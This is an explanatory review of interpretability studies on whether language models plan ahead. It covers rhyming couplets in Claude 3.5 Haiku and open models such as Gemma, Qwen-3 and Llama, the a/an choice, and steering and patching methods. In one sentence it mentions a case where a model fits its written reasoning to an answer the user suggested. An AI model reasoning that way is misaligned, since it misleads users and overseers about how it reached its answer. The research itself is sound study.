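The edits to the last word are evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break also appeared in this graph, where they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". A comparison is an easy way to end a line about hunger with an animal.

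When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The edit changed the very next word, several tokens before the rhyme, and the new words fit the new ending, "habit". If the model chose a rhyme only at the end of the line, we would not expect the edit to change the words before it.

The model also wrote the whole second line 500 times under each edit, sampling words instead of always taking the most likely one. A dash means the word isn't among the common endings listed.

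| Edit at the line break | rabbit | habit | it | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 34% | 34% | – |
| suppress "rabbit" | 2% | 26% | 44% | – |
| suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | – | – | 30% | – |
| suppress both and inject "green" | – | – | – | 73% |

Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated lines ending in that word, but "habit" became less common too, and the drop is larger than chance would usually produce with 500 lines. Lines ending in "it" increased most. Even without an edit, a third of the lines ended in "it", as in "he just had to have it", and neither of the two candidates in the graph accounts for those. The model did switch from "rabbit" to "habit" in the two tests that began partway through the line, but it did not generally fall back on that second choice when it could write any line.

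The "green" edit is more convincing because it made "green" the last word of nearly three-quarters of the lines, even though the word doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and was not a common ending without the edit. The model led up to the word in different ways, such as by describing a rabbit as "so youthful and green". Some of the other lines mention green in the middle and end on "sheen" or "red", so the injected feature seems to favour green as a subject as well as an ending.

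### Twenty-five other poems

To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" when "green" was injected and about "a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word can override the rhyme.

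If the researchers tried both words in every poem, they succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Their criterion for success may also have been loose, since one of the successes they show for "rabbit" ends in "hare". That would make sense if the feature represents the animal more than the word, but a plan for a rhyme needs a particular word.

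The 70% measures how often researchers could make the model use an ending they chose, not how often it plans one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other half, or that the model may not always plan. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

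### Why this was stronger than decoding

Pochinkov and colleagues decoded information about a paragraph from the line break before it, but didn't show that the model used it to prepare later words. Lindsey and colleagues changed the information at the line break in the couplet, and the model wrote a different last word and different words leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

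The edits also left the rest of the text in place, unlike Pal and colleagues' transplants into an unrelated prompt. Haiku could still attend to the carrot and to "grab it", but the edit at the line break outweighed them.

A probe is trained on labelled examples of what the researcher hopes to find, whereas the cross-layer transcoder was trained only to imitate the MLPs. The researchers found the candidate words by tracing "rabbit" back through the graph. They still had to interpret the features, but they say they chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of the edits.

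Lindsey and colleagues go further and describe the model as "considering multiple alternatives". Two candidates were active at the same time, and suppressing one could lead the model to use the other. This is evidence that the model had more than one possible plan, but not yet evidence of search. As with the two lines in Leela, each candidate might simply raise the probability of its own word, and the experiment didn't identify a value that the model uses to compare them.

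The experiment also doesn't show whether the model stores "rabbit" at the line break only because it helps with later words, which Wu and colleagues would call pre-caching, or also because it helps choose the first word of the next line.

### How far the result reaches

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". Joshua Batson, a senior member of the team, told VentureBeat that planning is "probably happening all over the place". That is a reasonable guess, but a rhyming couplet is an unusually favourable case, because it is clear in advance that the last word must rhyme.

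The plan is also only one word, about seven words ahead, and the model already has a feature for that word. Lindsey and colleagues point out that more complex plans can't each have a ready-made feature, and they don't know how a model would combine features to represent such a plan. Their paper describes one other case of the model working backwards, in which it fits its written reasoning to an answer the user has suggested.

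The edits were many times stronger than normal activity, so the usual doubts about strong steering apply. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try edits at several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which favours positive results. When they compared the same edits in the stand-in and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in the layers after that. Because of how the edits work, features within the edited layers respond as the graph predicts even if the graph is wrong about the model, so those responses don't test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the text the model writes, which are the main evidence for planning in the couplet.

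The largest gap is that the graph doesn't explain attention. It shows that information about "rabbit" travels from the line break to the end of the next line, but not why the attention heads there attend to the line break. Ameisen and colleagues give a simpler example, in which Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier sentence about visiting Aunt Sally. The graph correctly traces the completion to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't explain how the model selected that word.

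*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method four months later. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a score, which the researchers split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In the Sally example, some heads attended to "Sally" because a feature there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the attention calculation, the model wrote other typical aunts' names instead. The same analysis could show what directs attention from "starving" to the line break.

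Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. But Anthropic released an open-source library for tracing circuits, which Hanna helped develop, and researchers later tested for planned rhymes in models whose weights anyone can download.

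## Testing open language models for planning (2025–2026)

The couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku covered one commercial model and about two dozen poems. Three groups of researchers have since looked for planning in models whose weights anyone can download. Each looked for an early representation of a later word or sound and checked whether it affected the words in between. One group found no planning when a small model completed the "grab it" couplet, another calls planning universal, and the third found it in simple grammar but saw little of it in poetry.

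### Planning and improvising

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) wanted a test for planning that would work on any text and at any distance ahead. They contrast planning with improvisation, in which a model selects a word only when it is about to write it. Their test uses features from sparse autoencoders trained on the output of each MLP. A feature at an earlier token counts as part of a plan for a later word only if it passes two checks.

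The first is future-token encoding. The researchers pass the feature's direction through the model's output stage, which turns it into a score for every word, and the later word has to be among the top few. The second is precursor influence. They subtract a multiple α of the feature's direction *d* from the activations at that token,

new *h* = *h* − α*d*

and let the model write on. The next word has to change, at least one word between it and the target has to change, and the target has to disappear from the text.

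If a feature promotes the later word but affects only the text immediately before that word, the researchers call this improvisation. They draw no conclusion if the edit turns the output into gibberish, or if the word was already in the prompt, because the model may only be copying it.

They tested Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model. Its 26 layers, with about 16,000 features each, give about 42 million places to check in a 100-token text (their paper says 4.2 million, apparently a slip). To narrow the search, they first found 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that together recovered at least 60% of the model's next-word prediction when everything else was set to zero. They kept the features that promoted some later word, sorted them into groups of about 50 that shared a layer, a token and a target, and edited each group together. If a group passed, they searched backwards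 for the earliest token at which the edit still removed the target.

Gemma completed the "grab it" couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed both checks. Features that promote "habit" affected the text only at the last word. Of the features that contributed to that word, one set responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Nainani and colleagues think the model combined these two signals at the end of the line and produced "habit" without a plan.

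This is a single couplet, and if Gemma had prepared for a sound without choosing a word, the test could easily have missed it.

### Plans in code

The researchers then examined the first 60 exercises that Gemma-2-2B solved from a collection of basic Python exercises. They used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which Google had trained further to follow requests. The procedure classified only 24 of the 60, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11.

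In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element and wrote:

sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

Python counts from zero, so the 1 refers to the second element. A feature at "sorted" already promoted "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket right after "marks", which sorts by the first element instead. The comma comes several tokens before the 1 and makes sense only if more instructions follow, so this is a plausible case of backward planning.

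Another example is less convincing. Gemma had to compute tetrahedral numbers and used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When the researchers suppressed features for the "2", it wrote an incorrect recursive function. They trace this plan back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But a language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The word "tetrahedral" comes after "find", so a feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula. The model may still have planned the "2" at a later token. But subtracting a large vector can pass both checks without removing a plan, and some of the other 12 cases may have the same problem.

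The base model (Gemma before instruction tuning) solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been on planning tasks about 1.3% of the time. The planning tasks may simply be harder, though.

Nainani and colleagues looked at why the base model failed. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features gave the correct answer. On a task that required sorting digits, the model prepared to write "max" and never sorted them. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. Two examples aren't much support for a general claim. The first does resemble the "rabbit" and "habit" case, in that two candidates were active and an edit decided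 between them.

### Steering a rhyme from one token

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a method simple enough to run on 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each rhyme family to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

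To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they follow the usual recipe for a steering vector, using the activations at one token near the end of each first line, in one layer:

*s* = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

Averaging removes much of what is specific to each line and keeps what the lines in a family share. In a made-up example with only two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a difference of (2, −1), which is multiplied by 1.5 to give the vector (3, −1.5). The researchers then give the model a new line that ends in "-ing" and add the vector at the same token and layer. If the activations there were (1.2, 1.8), they become (4.2, 0.3). The researchers change nothing else, and the model writes the second line by itself.

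In one example, the first line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma-2-9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

For each model and pair of rhyme families, Maar and colleagues steered at whichever layer and token gave the strongest effect. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which were already poor at rhyming. The researchers take these results as evidence of forward planning. However, in every model the steering vector worked at the last word of the first line, where it may only change the sound the model has to match. Other researchers took up this problem later in 2026.

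Steering towards a particular word was harder. Maar and colleagues tried to switch the last word of the second line between "night" and "light" when the first line ended in "tight". The probability of the wanted word shifted by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. So these models may prepare mainly for a sound and less often choose a particular word in advance. If the same is true of Gemma-2-2B, it would help explain why Nainani and colleagues found no sign of "habit" before the end of the line.

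### Writing the last word again

A new rhyme doesn't show that the model prepared for it. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word of each, and had the same model fill it in without the first line. For example, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "brick" with one about a house that

And stood for years, enduring every ___

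Without the line about the brick, the model has no line to rhyme with. If it still tends to write "trick", the words before the gap must make that ending more likely. For each rhyme family, the researchers generated 1,000 couplets, 50 for each test line, and counted how often the word the model filled in belonged to the original family.

Some refilled words would match by chance, since "-ight" words are common in verse. The researchers estimated the chance rate from how often the same model filled the gaps with words from the other rhyme families. All 23 models scored above chance. The researchers also took lines written under steering and ran the test on them with the steering switched off. The models filled in the new rhyme about as often as they filled in the original rhyme in normal lines.

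The test is fairer because it includes second lines that failed to rhyme. If it had included only successful rhymes, a model that improvised would also have scored well, because improvising succeeds most often when a rhyming word happens to fit the line.

But the subject of the second line could also make the rhyme more likely. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness and stars, and a second line on the same subject may well end in "bright" even if the model didn't plan a rhyme. The steering results make this explanation less likely, because the first line in those tests came from a different rhyme family. They don't rule it out, because a vector averaged over words such as "night" and "light" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

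Maar and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each position in the second line. In one couplet by Gemma-3-27B, steering changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". Larger models and instruction-tuned ones generally showed changes at more positions, but size had much less effect on how early in the line the first change appeared. These measurements show that steering affects the middle of the line, but only the refilling test shows whether the new words suit the new rhyme.

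### Questions answered with "a" or "an"

Unlike most text, poems have a form that requires a particular ending, so Maar and colleagues also used ordinary questions. They chose 20 nouns and paired each noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", such as "elephant" with "whale". They computed steering vectors from questions that suggest one noun or the other, and usually got the best results by adding the vectors at the last word of the question.

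In all 23 models, steering from "elephant" towards "whale", or the equivalent for similar pairs, made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering in the opposite direction did the reverse. The nouns were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one animal, steering towards another produced that other animal much less often than a question about it would have.

However, the vector might encode the article itself, because questions about elephants and questions about whales differ both in the animal and in whether the answer starts with "an". If the vector changes the article directly, the model need not have planned the noun.

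A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B tested whether steering changes a later word only by changing the word before it. The model was asked questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and had to begin its answer with "Now there". The right verb depends on a number that the model hasn't yet written. When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to 1 in 9.0%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered 1, so the change of verb alone doesn't explain the change of number.

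In the other direction, steering changed the verb from "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number from 1 to 3, as one would expect if the vector carried mostly grammar. The experiment shows the model using a planned number in only a small minority of cases.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced the route from noun to article inside the model. They studied Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts contained one completed example followed by a description, such as

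Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is

They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 of which need "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so they reported recall: for each article, the share of cases needing it in which the model writes it. They also reported recall for "is" and "are" in subtraction problems about animals, and for the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

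| Model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none (always "a") | fail |
| 4B | partial | just below chance |
| 8B | higher, but still partial | perfect |
| 14B | above 80% | perfect |

All the models had a recall above 80% for "a". In Spanish, recall for "la" rose with model size but never exceeded 60%.

The small models could subtract, but they failed to choose a verb that agreed with the number. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, the small models gave the correct number even when the verb was wrong, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog".

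In the 14B model, the feature circuit for the accountant prompt operates entirely at the final word, "is". Ordinary features that represent accountants in any context, like the "rabbit" features in Haiku, feed into features that promote "accountant" or its first letters. These activate features that promote the right article, and the model writes "an". Other features represent that an article comes next and promote both "a" and "an".

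Hanna and Ameisen tested this with two edits. They set the planned-word features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. The first edit reduced the probability of the right article and the second raised it sharply, but almost only in cases that need "an". A made-up example shows why. In it, "a" starts with a score of 5 and "an" with 4, because "a" is more common.

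| Model and edit | "a" | "an" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model: planned word adds 1.5 to "an" | 5 | 5.5 | an |
| Strong model, planned-word features at zero | 5 | 4 | a |
| Weak model: planned word adds only 0.3 | 5 | 4.3 | a |
| Weak model, planned-word features times five | 5 | 5.5 | an |

For a noun like "biologist", "a" wins with or without help from the planned word, so the edits make little difference.

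The amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which apparently have a similar mechanism but don't use it reliably. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planned-word features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models seldom had any active. As a control, the researchers edited the same number of randomly chosen features. Setting these to zero occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying them didn't improve it.

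Most of the planned-word features' influence on the choice of "a" or "an" passes through later features, including the ones that promote an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature might instead raise "an" directly, because its output direction happened to overlap with the direction for "an". They repeated the edits while freezing all the other features, which left only the direct effect. Setting the planned-word features to zero then did much less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. When they amplified planned-word features in ordinary stories, the model often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which also suggests that these features don't raise the articles by themselves.

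Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and simply begin writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the circuit has a similar structure.

The researchers found a similar result in Chinese, where a measure word comes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten sentences, they replaced the features for the planned noun with those from another sentence. The models then wrote the other noun's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. Blocking the indirect effects roughly halved the success rate.

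This is the clearest evidence of backward planning in an open model, though the plan reaches only two words ahead.

### New rhymes for Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, and about 80% if only the vowel had to match, as in "craze" and "page".

In the larger models, most of the circuits for the rhyming word had the same form. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention heads then bring over features for the sound, such as "-ayed", and these produce a word like "laid".

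The researchers confirmed several of these steps with edits. Amplifying the features for an approaching line ending made the models rhyme more than two words too early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features in couplets that the model normally completed with a rhyme reduced the share of rhyming lines to below 20%.

The sound features at the end of the first line were the best candidates for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme by 7, then let the model write the second line. The 8B and 14B models matched the new rhyme exactly in about 40% of cases and matched its vowel in up to 60%. This meets their condition for forward planning, and 40% is a fair result because the 14B model normally produces exact rhymes only 60% of the time.

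To test for backward planning, the researchers took the original and steered versions of each second line and removed the last word from both. They then had the model finish each version while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had arranged the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original. The two rates were about the same.

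The researchers also had the model finish the steered lines with steering turned off. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the steered lines still allowed the old ending. Steering did change the words in the middle. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines produced by ordinary random sampling did. But those changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

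Some couplets were exceptions, with a few circuits in the 14B model containing features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in simple children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen describe this as a possible form of local planning, which covers a short phrase but not a whole line.

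### How the two tests differ

Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any in couplets. The choice of models can't explain much of this difference, since both groups tested Qwen-3. The two groups used the same name for quite different tests.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line present when the model fills in the last word | no | yes |
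| Steering towards the new rhyme at that point | no | yes |
| Comparison | how often other rhyme families appear | the original line, with the same steering |
| Result | above chance in all 23 models | steered line about as good as the original |

Maar and colleagues test whether the second line makes its rhyme any more likely. They remove the first line and turn off the steering, so only the second line can favour a rhyme, and the test can detect even a small preference. If "-ight" words filled the gap 5% of the time by chance and 15% of the time after a line steered towards "-ight", the test would count that as backward planning, even though other words would fill the gap 85% of the time.

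Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the steered line leads to the new rhyme better than a line written for a different rhyme. In this test, the intervention strongly steers the model's choice of the last word. If that effect is usually either strong enough to produce the new rhyme after any line or too weak to produce it at all, a line that slightly favors the rhyme will make almost no difference. Many of the steered lines also never reached the new rhyme, so there is no reason to expect them to lead up to it, and including them makes the average difference smaller.

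Both tests remove only the last word, so the phrase just before it remains. "Bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light", so a model could score well on the refilling test by preparing only those few words, which would be the local planning that Hanna and Ameisen occasionally saw. Removing the last five or six words would better show whether a model plans the whole line.

So the two results are compatible. The refilling test is better evidence on whether models prepare for the rhyme in the second line, and models of all sizes do, at least somewhat. To judge how much that preparation affects the outcome, the comparison of steered and original lines is better evidence, and it shows that in Qwen-3 the preparation mostly doesn't matter much. Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is "a universal mechanism" is defensible if any measurable preparation counts as planning, but misleading if readers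 take it to mean that a one-billion-parameter model chooses a rhyming word and builds a line around it, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit".

### Why larger models might plan more

Both papers report that planning gets stronger with model size, and Hanna and Ameisen add that forward planning improves sooner than backward planning. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to represent the later word and also learn what that word requires of the words before it, which differs from case to case. Knowing that "accountant" takes "an" doesn't help a model lead up to "laid". Training may therefore produce backward planning mechanisms only after the model has used up easier ways of reducing its errors, and a small model may not have room for many of these mechanisms.

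On this account, planning should appear piece by piece, starting with patterns that are common and have a large effect on the loss. The choice between "a" and "an" is much more common in English text than rhyming couplets are. Maar and colleagues' results fit this account. In Gemma-2-9B, they found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice between two continuations. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, and a different head was important for that task.

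Hanna and Ameisen's second explanation, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, is that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. During training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an", so its mistake doesn't enter the text it continues from. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that train on text they generate, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, because those models have to continue from their own mistakes.

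Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models are only weak evidence on this question, because instruction tuning doesn't always involve training on the model's own text. The results are also mixed. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on their planning measures. In Qwen-3, the instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", but the base versions were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen think this difference comes from the content of the training data, because the "is"/"are" task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises, while the "a"/"an" task looks more like ordinary text.

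## Where the planned rhyme is held (2026)

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at the last word of a couplet's first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. In the couplet "She felt a sudden sense of fright / and hoped that dawn would end the night", that word is "fright". In the Claude experiment, the edit that worked was at the line break, just after the first line's last word. This difference in position affects what the edits show.

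When a model writes the second line, its attention heads could look back at "fright" whenever they need the sound. Alternatively, the network could work out at the line break that the next line should end in "-ight", or even in "night", and later tokens could read that from the line break. Only the second method stores a plan in advance at the line break. A model using the first may still prepare for the rhyme as it writes, but it would do so word by word.

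### What probes find at the line break

The couplet comes from *Where's the Plan?* (2026), in which Ma and Rui tested 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first lines of 1,200 couplets, let it write the second lines, and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word it would use. Each probe read the activations at one token in one layer.

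The rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. As a control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on 1,200 passages of ordinary text, where probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. The probes did far better in couplets, and best at "fright" and at the line break. Once the model had begun the second line, the rhyme was harder to read from the new tokens.

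The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clear in the largest model of each family but not in models with up to eight billion parameters.

The control shows that words so far ahead aren't normally readable, but it doesn't show that the line break holds a plan. In a couplet, "fright" narrows down the word eight tokens later, whereas in ordinary text usually no single earlier word does. If the line break holds only a copy of the sound of "fright", a probe could learn from a thousand examples that "night" and "light" often follow. Ma and Rui raise a similar objection themselves, that the line break may collect information about the rhyme that the model never uses.

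### The one model that hands over the rhyme

To test whether the models use the planned rhyme, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on the "fright" prompt, replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

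In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching changed the rhyme at "fright" but not at the line break. Around layer 30, the effect at "fright" dropped sharply while the effect at the line break rose, to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. By that depth, the network has apparently copied the rhyme to the line break, and later tokens read it from there.

No other model they tested did this. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

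| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten smaller models that the table leaves out, patching at the line break never changed more than 7% of lines. Probes can read the planned rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing it there makes almost no difference to what they write.

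The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 generated lines each. Lines from the same pair aren't independent tests, so Ma and Rui calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, which gave a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the weakest pair showed a far larger effect than the other models did. A bigger test using steering vectors and ten rhyme families found the same contrast between the largest models of the three model families. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time.

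### Five heads that carry it

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each one attends from the line break to the last word and patched several together.

In their stricter version of this test, they first replaced only the activations at "fright" with those from "fear" and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran the normal "fright" prompt and inserted the recorded outputs of the chosen heads. With the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, 57% of lines switched to the new rhyme. That is about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. Using 15 heads instead of five reduced the rate to 32%, which they don't explain. With so few pairs, the 90% is a rough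 estimate, and its interval extends above 100%.

These heads copy from "fright", so they may carry only its sound. If so, the line break would hold the sound that the next line must end on, with the choice between "night" and "light" still open. This fits the difficulty Maar and colleagues had in steering Gemma-3-27B towards one of those two words when they also intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features in Haiku seem more specific than a rhyme sound.

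### Two places to read from

Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller open model than Gemma-3-27B, also has a usable rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues had tried steering there, and it had a pronounced effect in both models. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models.

In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a couplet with that rhyme, the feature is also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the line break. This fits the steering result that Llama can't be steered at the line break.

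The models still use the last word of the first line as well as the line break. In Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line attend to both positions. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed when only one was blocked, but it could no longer rhyme well when both were. Its lines led up to the rhyme best when it could attend to both.

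Gemma-3-27B may normally use the rhyme stored at the line break and turn to "fright" only when the line break is blocked. That would reconcile this result with the handover, where patching "fright" after layer 30 has little effect. Patching "fright" leaves a rhyme at the line break that the model can still use, while blocking the line break makes that rhyme unavailable. The line break would then influence the rhyme without being necessary for it.

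### An effect just before the missing word

Jacopin (2026) repeated the Claude experiment on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders that anyone can download. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* first reported in April that the main pattern had replicated. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early decision that later layers don't correct.

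The prompts were four-line poems with only the last word missing. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth line reads "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected a feature for "around", repeating the edit at each token in turn. The edit left the probability of "around" near 0.00000005 at every token except the last one in the prompt, where the probability rose to 0.457.

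Like the edits to Haiku, this one worked at a single position. But that position was right before the missing word, so the model had no words left in which to prepare for it. An edit there can change the next word without any plan. The example was also unusually successful. In Gemma, only nine of 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme gave the injected word a probability of at least 10%.

The April paper compares Jacopin's best results, 52% and 78%, with the 70% success rate on Haiku, but these figures measure different things. Jacopin's are the highest probabilities of a single next word, and the 70% is the share of attempts in which Haiku wrote a whole line ending in the injected word.

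### Six methods that failed

Before using the transcoders this way, Jacopin tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching. None made the intended word the most likely next word. The steering vectors failed in all 2,520 trials. Jacopin concluded that methods that work directly on the residual stream cannot detect planning, and that only transcoders had revealed it.

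This is hard to reconcile with the results of Maar and colleagues, who steered 23 models with the same kind of vector. It also doesn't fit Ma and Rui's finding that patching the last word of the first line in Llama 3.2 1B changed the rhyme in 59% of lines.

Jacopin offers two reasons for the failures. The six methods added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one, and the test counted a success only when the intended word was the most likely. Raising that word's probability from almost zero to 48% would still count as a failure if another word remained more likely. But this standard can't explain all the results, because in a test with 20 rhyme groups, steering didn't raise any group's probability to even 0.5%.

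Where the vector was added and which words counted as a success probably matter more. Jacopin added it at the end of a nearly finished line and tried to produce one particular word. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the models still had a whole line to write, and any word with the right sound counted. Few words make sense after "And found a hidden passage", so a vector that promotes a general sound has few suitable words to favour. The failures therefore don't show that the residual stream lacks information about the rhyme.

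### The corrections

In July 2026, Jacopin published a corrected version. The most important correction is that the position the April version called the planning site was the last token of the prompt, not the line break. Further experiments had shown that the line break has no effect on the rhyme in these models. The finding that a single position matters replicated, but the finding about which position did not.

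Jacopin also withdrew some measurements of features at the last token, because the code had read the activations after the MLP instead of before it. None of the steering results depended on these measurements. The new version limits the claim about transcoders to the six methods tested and drops the claim to be first. The earlier version concluded that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. The new version presents this as a hypothesis, because it was based on two models that differ in much more than depth. The remaining changes fix citations, relabel some numbers and define "prolepsis" more carefully.

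### A follow-up with whole lines

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) reports the further experiments, which used four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and six sets of transcoders. In all seven combinations tested, edits at the line break left the rhyme unchanged. Edits were effective at the last token of the prompt or, in one case, at the token before it.

A control with randomly chosen features helps explain why. Most of these features also raised the probability of their own words, with the largest increase at the last token, though usually by far less than the chosen rhyme features did. So the position with the largest effect shows where an edit can most easily change the next word, but it is only weak evidence of where the model decides on a rhyme.

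Jacopin then ended the prompts at the line break, so the models had to write the whole last line, as Haiku did. Injecting "around" there in Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". Across 8,640 lines from three models, the edits never reliably changed the rhyme.

In Haiku, by contrast, the injected word "green" mostly came at the end of the line. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers found the features. Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from the rhyming word to the line break. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the open transcoders and instead chose features by the words they promote. Such features may only make the model write a word immediately, and a search based on them could miss a plan that takes another form.

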